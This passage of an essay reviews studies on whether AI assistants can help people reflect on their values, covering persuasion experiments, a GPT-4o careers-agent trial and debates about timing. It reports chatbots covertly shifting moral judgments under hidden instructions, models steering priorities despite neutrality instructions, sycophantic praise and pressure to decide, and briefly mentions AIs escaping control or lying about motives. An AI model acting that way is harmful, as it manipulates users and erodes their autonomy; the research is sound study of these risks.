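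It is hard to say whether this was a distortion. Perhaps the conversations reminded people of personal interests they had wrongly neglected. But three companies' models, all instructed to stay neutral, moved people in the same direction. Participants' opinions of the models did not reliably predict who had moved, so asking users whether an assistant seemed fair would probably not have revealed the effect.

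The conversations also affected participants' advice, which shared more words and ideas with the messages each participant had received than with messages from someone else's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma. But Rahman and colleagues found no sign that participants' advice or value rankings became more alike.

The cause of the shift is less certain. The fixed text only restated considerations already in the dilemma, while the models could raise new ones, and the conversations took nearly four minutes longer. The new ideas or extra time might explain the shift just as well as the back-and-forth. Participants were also advising strangers, and the researchers did not score whether the advice itself favoured personal or social concerns.

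The quick return to normal would be reassuring if a user slept on a decision, but less so if the billionaire signed his will right after talking to an assistant.

Effects can last longer when a chatbot is trying to persuade. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people in Hong Kong rated on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed poorly. They then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to change their ratings, and non-moral subjects with another.

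When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 about two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was later 4.7. Participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots equally likeable and convincing, which suggests that they had not noticed the attempt to persuade them. The differences between the immediate and later ratings were small enough to be due to chance, although the abstract describes the effect as growing over the two weeks.

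The result is harder to interpret because the chatbot nearly always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway when people rate something again. The comparison ratings averaged about 5.5, already near the middle, so they would not have shown this drift. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out drift as the explanation.

The two experiments' findings about how long effects last may be compatible. Teng and colleagues asked about the same acts again, while Rahman and colleagues asked about a new dilemma. A person's opinion about one case might stay changed even if their general priorities soon return to what they were, and many people who consult an assistant have one case in mind.

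*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,269 people read advice for or against sacrificing one life to save five. ChatGPT's advice influenced people's judgments whether or not it came with a reason. An assistant that answers a moral question with only a verdict can therefore keep a person from reflecting at all.

People may be harder to persuade when real money is at stake. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants had a chance to win £97 and discussed with a language model or another person how much of it to give to the Against Malaria Foundation. They preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind of advice changed how much they gave. Hackenburg and colleagues, by contrast, found that AI raised real donations when that was its goal. The model in the £97 study was instructed only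 to give advice and stay on topic.

If a participant's decision didn't change, the help may have been good or useless. Some participants may have given the same amount but understood their reasons better afterwards. To find out, researchers would have to measure whether each person's choice fitted their values better than it otherwise would have, which none of these four experiments did.

### Assistants built for reflection

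People can also reflect by writing alone, which is nearly free, so a purpose-built assistant ought to do better than that. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2026) examines a trial comparing the two. Young adults spent four days thinking about their careers, choosing a goal, an obstacle to work on and some concrete steps. The researchers randomly assigned some to talk it through with a GPT-4o agent and the rest to answer nearly identical questions in an online form. They ran the trial first with 165 students and then with a national US sample, of whom 224 finished.

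In the national sample, people who used the agent ended slightly less committed to their career plans and slightly more doubtful than those who used the form. They also had a weaker sense of purpose and meaning. These effects were small, at most 0.08 on a standardised scale. A month later, the agent's users were exploring a wider range of careers, and this effect was somewhat larger, at 0.13.

The programme was meant to help people explore and then commit, so by that standard the agent did worse. Doubt may still have been the right result for some participants, for example if a student realised she had chosen law only to please her father. We can't tell from the trial whose doubts were justified, but the weaker sense of purpose is harder to see as a benefit.

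Nepal and colleagues then classified all 17,930 messages from the agent's conversations and compared its behaviour with its instructions in the national trial.

| Instruction to the agent | What it did |
|---|---|
| Keep replies to one or two sentences | Complied in 72% of replies |
| Do not be overly agreeable or validate everything | Praised or reassured the user in 52% of replies |
| Ask gently challenging questions | Challenged the user in 1.2% of replies; 55% of users never received a challenge |

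The agent's instructions in the student trial had not mentioned challenges, yet it made them at almost the same rate, 1.1 percent, so adding the instruction seems to have had no effect. The model could raise doubts and occasionally did, for instance by asking someone how they would adapt if their posts got less attention than they hoped, so the failure was mainly one of disposition rather than ability. GPT-4o is an old model, and a newer one might follow such an instruction better.

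The agent praised people about half the time, whether they were exploring options, describing a problem or typing a very short answer. People who received more praise did no worse than others on any outcome. This does not rule out harm from sycophancy, because the researchers could not judge whether the agent was agreeing with bad plans.

Pressing people to decide was the only behaviour that could be linked to a worse outcome. In one exchange, the agent asked whether a participant would rather seek advice or apply for jobs widely. The participant wanted to do both. The agent then asked which felt like the right next step, and the participant replied, "I guess reaching out first". When people declined to choose, the agent almost always asked again. Just over half then gave a decision, but they worded these decisions less firmly than others.

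People who received more of these demands reported more doubt at the end, even allowing for how doubtful they were at the start. The association was fairly strong, at 0.25 on the standardised scale, and was the only one of 32 that remained significant after correction for the number of tests. It may not be causal, because undecided people prompted the agent to ask more often. In the smaller student trial, the association was too weak to distinguish from chance.

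If pressure did cause the doubt, the agent was failing to recognise when a person's values didn't settle the answer, or when the person needed more time. Similarly, if the billionaire's valet asked him every evening to choose between the malaria charity and the hospital, after a week the billionaire might name one to end the questioning, and then wonder whether he meant it.

Participants tended to sound more certain at the end of a session than at the beginning, so a developer who graded only the transcripts would probably have concluded that the agent was working. The problem appeared only in comparison with the people who had filled in a form.

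Nepal and colleagues suggest replacing instructions about an agent's manner with rules that designers can check by counting. The agent could use at most one praising phrase per reply, and none when it asks for a decision. A second model could be used only to raise one counterpoint per session. They have not tested these changes, and an agent may follow such a rule and still raise a pointless objection. But designers would at least know when it broke one.

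Researchers have tested other purpose-built assistants in different ways. *Reflecti-Mate* (2026) describes an assistant that tracks how a person reflects on a decision and uses this to judge when to broaden the discussion and when to go deeper. If asked for a recommendation, the assistant says it can't give advice. Its designers compared it with another version of the same assistant and asked users how effective they found it. That comparison can show whether users like the tracking, but not whether the assistant helps people more than a notebook or an ordinary chatbot would.

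The design of *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) is better suited to that purpose. Before discussing a public policy in groups of three, participants spent seven minutes talking to a Socratic AI assistant, writing down their position alone, or watching an unrelated video. Comparing the AI and writing conditions separates what the AI contributes from what people gain by stopping to think. The same design could test how well AI assistants help people with personal decisions.

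None of these trials compared a purpose-built assistant with an ordinary one, so they don't show whether deliberate design does better. The career trial suggests that a careful prompt, the simplest form of deliberate design, may not be enough.

More ambitious proposals exist, but they are still mostly plans. In February 2026, Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* described a range of tools that developers might build. One group, called "angels-on-the-shoulder", would help people make the best decisions they are capable of, and includes support for reflection. The paper also proposes tests that would let people compare how reliably AI systems avoid bias, sycophancy and manipulation. Rahman and colleagues' results suggest that such tests should measure effects on users as well as the systems' replies, because people's priorities shifted in their study even though the models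 had been instructed not to recommend anything.

### Why today's assistants are not a clean test

Developers already shape how ordinary assistants deal with values, so these assistants don't show what happens by default, and comparing them with purpose-built ones doesn't show everything that deliberate work adds. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants Claude to have, and the company says the document plays a crucial role in training. Carlsmith, one of its two lead authors, argues that developers will have to work at eliciting human-like philosophy.

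These are stated aims, and the results may differ. Anthropic warns on its web page for *Claude's Constitution* that training is difficult and that Claude might not always live up to the document.

Developers had also shaped earlier assistants through training. Anthropic had trained the models studied in *Values in the Wild* to be helpful, honest and harmless, and Huang and colleagues found that the values Claude expressed largely fitted that description. OpenAI had a reward signal that limited flattery until the GPT-4o update weakened it. According to Sharma and colleagues, developers now often train models on artificial examples generated from written specifications or constitutions.

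A defender of the default view could say that all of this is ordinary assistant training, since customers dislike being manipulated and companies will work to prevent it. That is a reasonable prediction, but the skill would then depend on companies noticing the problem and choosing to spend money on it, rather than emerging from general capability alone.

Sharma and colleagues ran one experiment that comes closer to isolating the effect of ordinary training. During training, developers often score an assistant's replies with a *preference model*, which predicts which replies people would prefer. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 create 3,600 artificial conversations that invited disempowering replies, for example by asking the assistant what to do. They kept the 360 most likely to draw such replies and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 possible replies to each. Picking the replies that a standard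 preference model scored highest barely changed the share that were disempowering. Training on those scores would probably not have made the problem much worse, but it would not have solved it. The experiment tested only one preference model, which Anthropic had already trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies.

Because both general ability and deliberate training shape how assistants respond, failures are more informative than successes. If an assistant helps someone well, either could be the reason. If it still steers people, or never challenges them, after its developers have tried to prevent this, the skill was evidently hard to produce in that system. Even then, the deliberate training might have caused the failure. For example, a developer that teaches its assistant to protect vulnerable users may also be teaching it to bring up healthy boundaries with everyone.

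A cleaner test would start with two copies of one model, trained identically except that one gets no training in helping users with their values. Researchers could randomly assign people facing real decisions to either copy, to a purpose-built assistant or to a blank notebook. Months later, the researchers would tell participants which way each assistant tended to lean and ask whether they still stood by their decisions. Repeating this with larger models would show whether the copy without the special training was catching up. Only a company that trains such models could easily run the experiment, and it would have to build an assistant it expected to be worse.

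## Whether help with values will arrive too late

AI assistants may learn to help people reflect on their values, but too late for many of the decisions that need it. If AI improves much faster at technical work, it will create new choices before it can help people think them through. Anyone who expects this skill to emerge as a by-product of general capability therefore also has to say when it will emerge.

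### Fast and slow feedback

In 2018 comments on *The limits of corrigibility*, Christiano suggested that AI's advantage over people may be greater on tasks with rapid feedback than on tasks without it. A programmer learns within seconds whether a program runs, but the billionaire may need years to find out whether he chose the right charity. Christiano emphasised this general problem more than any one example of it, including moral competence. He added that this might be because he had possible solutions to the general problem, including debate between AI systems and *iterated amplification*. In iterated amplification, a person answers hard questions with the help of many copies of an AI, and developers then train a better AI to match those answers.

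A general solution to delayed feedback would help the billionaire, but it might not be enough, because his valet may have altered the judgment he uses to give that feedback. Engineers who design a flood barrier may also wait decades for a real test, but their design doesn't change how anyone reads the water level.

Dai doubted that an AI could simply be cautious about values while other fields advanced very fast. A modest difference in speed matters more when everything speeds up. If philosophy normally advances half as fast as technology, technology takes 40 years to get 20 years ahead. If AI makes both ten times faster, that takes four years. One writer pictured the result as a society with the science of 1960 and the philosophy of 1460. An individual could fall behind even if philosophy kept up, because people don't reflect ten times faster when their assistants do.

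It is unclear how much harm this would do. In a related discussion, one researcher tentatively guessed that philosophical mistakes would do humanity only modest harm over the next "subjective century", roughly a century's worth of thought and change, however few calendar years it takes. Even if that is right, individuals could still be badly harmed, for example by giving away a fortune and then regretting it.

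### How similar the work is, and who will pay for it

The writer who compared 1960 with 1460 thought that whether philosophy keeps pace would depend on how similar its methods are to those of science and technology, and on how strong the incentives are to automate each.

Dai thinks the methods of science and philosophy differ a great deal, because science has a reasonable formal account of ideal prediction and philosophy has no equivalent. That account is *Solomonoff induction*, a mathematical rule that favours simpler explanations of the data. The philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that philosophy is a science, though, like mathematics, not a natural one, and that it differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from each other. If he is right, an AI that can do the other sciences should be able to do philosophy too.

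One critic replaced "philosophy" with "religion" in a list of Williamson's claims and thought it read almost as well. The list left out Williamson's arguments, so the substitution does not refute him. The critic's better point was that AI systems that adopted a bad moral creed might never encounter anything that corrected them, whereas systems that decided two plus two was five would soon run into trouble.

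Helping people reflect on their values takes some abilities that scientific research also uses and some that it mostly doesn't. Finding out what a gift would achieve is like any other research. Leaving a person free to decide, when the assistant can predict what will sway them, is less like scientific work, so progress in science is a poor guide to when assistants will be able to do it.

The incentives also favour technical work, since companies can sell faster software development and better drugs. Developers may have an indirect incentive to improve help with values if people's uncertainty starts to hold up other work. An AI agent that spends days on a badly chosen goal wastes its customer's money, so its developer has a reason to help customers decide what they want. But this incentive ends once the instructions are clear enough to act on. It might even encourage developers to make assistants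 press for a decision, which was the one behaviour linked to greater doubt in the trial of an AI careers agent.

### Whether people want help reflecting

People bring personal decisions to AI. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined a random sample of a million conversations and found that roughly 6 percent asked for perspective on what to do next. According to the University of Michigan, 27 percent of these were about health and wellness, 26 percent about careers, 12 percent about relationships and 11 percent about personal finance. Someone with a health question may need only facts, but decisions about careers and relationships often depend on what a person values. Those two subjects made up a little over 2 percent of the whole sample.

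However, people who ask for guidance may not want to reflect. A woman who asks whether to leave her job, for example, may want a quick answer.

Some evidence suggests that people want more than answers from AI. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, an AI interviewer spoke with Claude users in 159 countries in December 2025. Baradell (2026) notes in *People Want AI to Help Them Grow, Not Just Get Things Done* that personal transformation ranked second among their hopes, after professional excellence, and that just 6 percent said AI had delivered it. He argues that most AI companies are missing an opportunity by selling productivity first. But personal transformation is a broad category, and people could want it without wanting to question their values. The participants were also Claude users willing to discuss their hopes with an AI, so they may be unusually keen on AI's help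 with this.

The American public's main hopes are more practical. In a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, Anthropic (2026) found that 48 percent put curing diseases among their top three hopes for AI and 36 percent chose helping people with disabilities. Technological progress and making life easier tied for third, at 23 percent each. But the two most common fears were job loss, at 64 percent, and cognitive dependency, at 56 percent. People who fear dependency might welcome an assistant that left the thinking to them, but the survey doesn't show whether they would choose it over one that gave quick answers.

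Early in 2023, when few people had much experience with AI assistants, three researchers published a survey of 1,000 Americans about what values smarter-than-human AI should have. They concluded that people may be open to AI that follows a "reflection procedure", a process for arriving at better values. People often read too much into this finding, because someone can want a government's AI adviser to reflect carefully without wanting to spend an evening examining their own beliefs.

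These figures show plenty of demand for guidance and some for personal growth, but they provide very little evidence about demand for reflection itself. Companies will probably build what customers can recognise and pay for. An assistant that makes people *feel* they have grown could satisfy many of those who want to grow, and it might sell before anyone builds one that helps them think.

### What machine checking adds

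Mathematics shows how quickly AI can advance in a field where computers can check much of the work. On 21 September 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that a model it had begun training on 28 August had already resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, and wrote in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took the equivalent of roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its premium service.

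OpenAI also published many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. About 42 percent of the main results had a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, hypotheses and citations. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he worries about the majority that have no Lean proof.

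Nobody has a comparable way to certify that the billionaire should prefer the malaria charity. If he wrote down his principles in a formal language, a computer could confirm that they imply he should give to it, but it would have to take the principles themselves as given, and those are what he is trying to work out.

Someone would also have to check that the formal principles were really his. Even in mathematics, a formal version may not match the original. OpenAI had earlier published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations that describe moving fluids, along with a Lean proof. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code did not correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the code probably contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced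 two different proofs. Similarly, a formal account of the billionaire's values could pass a computer's checks and still describe a slightly different person. Mathematicians can compare the code with the paper, but he has no finished text to compare with the account.

So far, the comparison shows a difference in checking but not in skill. The model that wrote the proofs might be better than any existing assistant at helping people reflect. Outsiders can't test this while OpenAI keeps the model private, and even after a release they would need a way to measure success. Help with values could therefore come late in a less obvious way, if a good assistant already existed but people couldn't tell it from a persuasive one.

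A faster AI would also save less time in reflection on values than in mathematics. According to Infobae, Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. If a computer has verified the proof, other mathematicians can use the theorem before he understands it. The billionaire can't benefit from reflection until he has done it himself, so an assistant that finished its analysis in three hours might still need months of his attention.

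### The case for waiting

Carlsmith proposes leaving many of the hardest questions until later. Developers would first build AIs that do not go rogue, for instance by killing people, copying themselves out of their developers' control or lying about their motives. He thinks it takes little sophisticated philosophy to recognise most such behaviour as wrong. These AIs could then do work that doesn't require them to reason exactly as people would, such as running safety experiments and preparing arguments that a new system is safe to release.

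People would then use these AIs to find a way to handle the more delicate questions. They might build AIs whose motives and reasoning are closer to ours, copy human brains into computers, or find ways for ordinary human judgment to settle more of the questions directly. In the meantime, an AI that was unsure about a philosophical question could often just ask people.

There are good reasons to develop capable AI first and leave research on values until later. This research is slow and few people do it, so capable AI might achieve more in a year than they could in twenty. Developers would also avoid building today's theories of good reflection into systems that will outlast those theories. Another participant in the debate similarly argues for postponing the philosophy until after AI arrives, as long as the AI's values can absorb what people later discover. But developers would need to know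 early on how to build an AI with such values.

The billionaire could follow the same policy. He could make small gifts now, keep most of his money and write a will that he can revise. If a much better assistant appears in five years, he will have lost little by waiting for it.

Carlsmith allows that the timing of the capability may matter, because people will depend on less advanced systems for important safety research. He also treats manipulation as a problem that can't wait, since those systems could already manipulate people.

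### What waiting can cost

Rapid change may force decisions before better help arrives. One participant in the debate about philosophy's pace imagines a well-meaning superintelligence that must quickly decide which alliances to join, how to modify itself and whether to grant a request that might conflict with its user's real values. Asking the user may not help, because the user may be bad at answering such questions. The AI may also be unable to predict what the user would conclude after long thought.

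Ordinary people could face smaller versions of this. An accountant whose firm automates her job may have to choose a new career before she has worked out what she wants from one. She can ask an AI assistant for advice, but her savings may run out before a better assistant comes out.

Waiting also has a drawback when nothing forces a decision, because values keep changing. Christiano wrote in 2018 that people can currently let their values develop in whatever way they most endorse, but that they lose this option whenever they let their values drift with less than the fullest reflection. He was arguing that AI was no worse in this respect than earlier social changes, but his point still counts against waiting. By the time a better assistant arrives, people may no longer hold the values they had hoped it would help them understand.

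People may also hand decisions to AI before it is ready. Anthropic let three outside groups, at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR, each analyse roughly 250,000 Claude conversations from April and May 2026. According to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*, the Stanford group found that 56 percent of conversations with a practical task involved something consequential or high-stakes. About 12 percent were high-stakes, rising to nearly a quarter in legal and financial guidance.

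We can tell from these figures how much can depend on the conversations, but not who made the decisions. A man who asks Claude to check a contract may already have decided to sign it. Even so, people clearly aren't waiting for a wiser system before bringing important matters to an assistant. If someone gets used to accepting an assistant's judgment on contracts and pensions, it would be natural to accept its judgment on whom to leave money to as well.

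### Questions that shape the later answers

Leaving a question to future AI works only if the AI starts with a suitable idea of what a good answer would be. In 2025, one writer on AI safety described a group of questions for which this is hard to guarantee. The answers to these questions help determine what counts as a catastrophic mistake, and nobody can objectively verify them.

The writer illustrates the problem with an imaginary conversation between two copies of an AI that has mastered everything with objective feedback. One copy defends its principles by saying that they have worked well in the past. The other replies that principles are the standard for judging whether something has worked. They consider asking more copies to reflect on the matter, but the two of them are already reflecting on it. Finally, they decide to look up their developers' views and idealise them, then realise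 they do not know what "idealise" means.

The first AIs asked such questions will influence how later AIs think about them, so a poor starting point could last. Even if the first AIs behaved well and got excellent results on tasks that people can check, that would not prove the starting point was right. The writer wants people to do some of the thinking in advance but leaves open how much.

Most of the writer's examples are remote from ordinary life, such as how an AI should bargain with distant civilisations. One exception is the question of which kinds of reflection are progress and which are manipulation or arbitrary drift. An assistant has to act on some answer to this question every time it helps a person think about their values, even if its developers have postponed working out the theory.

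People could also commit too early to one idea of what good reflection is. The writer imagines an AI that promises to do whatever a wiser version of itself would have wanted, but defines "wiser" by its current beliefs about good reasoning. If those beliefs change, it must still keep the old promise. Similarly, the billionaire might instruct his trustees to fund whatever he would have chosen "after reading all the evidence", and later decide that reading studies was the wrong way to find out what he owes his home town. He can change the instruction while he is alive, which makes his position safer than the AI's, but his trustees will have to follow it after his death.

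### When delay is harmless

A donor who gives a little each year can wait for better help, as long as he stays open to changing his mind. If a better assistant later shows him something he had missed, he can change his next gift. Many choices about hobbies, habits and even jobs are similar, because people can try something and go back.

The condition about keeping the question open is easy to overlook. Suppose that while he waits, the donor talks every week to a present-day assistant that habitually starts with figures. By the time a better assistant arrives, he may be so sure that only figures matter that he sees nothing left to discuss and has no wish to reverse his gifts, even though he could do so as easily as before.

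Delay does more obvious harm when people must decide before better help arrives. A woman deciding whether to move in with her dying father needs the best help she can get this month, because she can't get that time back, whatever is discovered later. Irrevocable gifts and wills raise the same problem, as does any standing instruction that an AI agent will carry out after its owner stops paying attention.

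Waiting will also help only if somebody eventually researches how to help people reflect on their values. More capable AI would make that research cheaper, but would not give companies a reason to pay for it if their customers were already satisfied.

Of the five parts of the skill, presenting options without steering has the strongest case for being worked on first. If an assistant steers a donor's choice, the donor may lose the doubts that would have made him look again. Leaving out a good charity is easier to correct, because the assistant can mention it the next year and the donor will probably be glad to hear of it.
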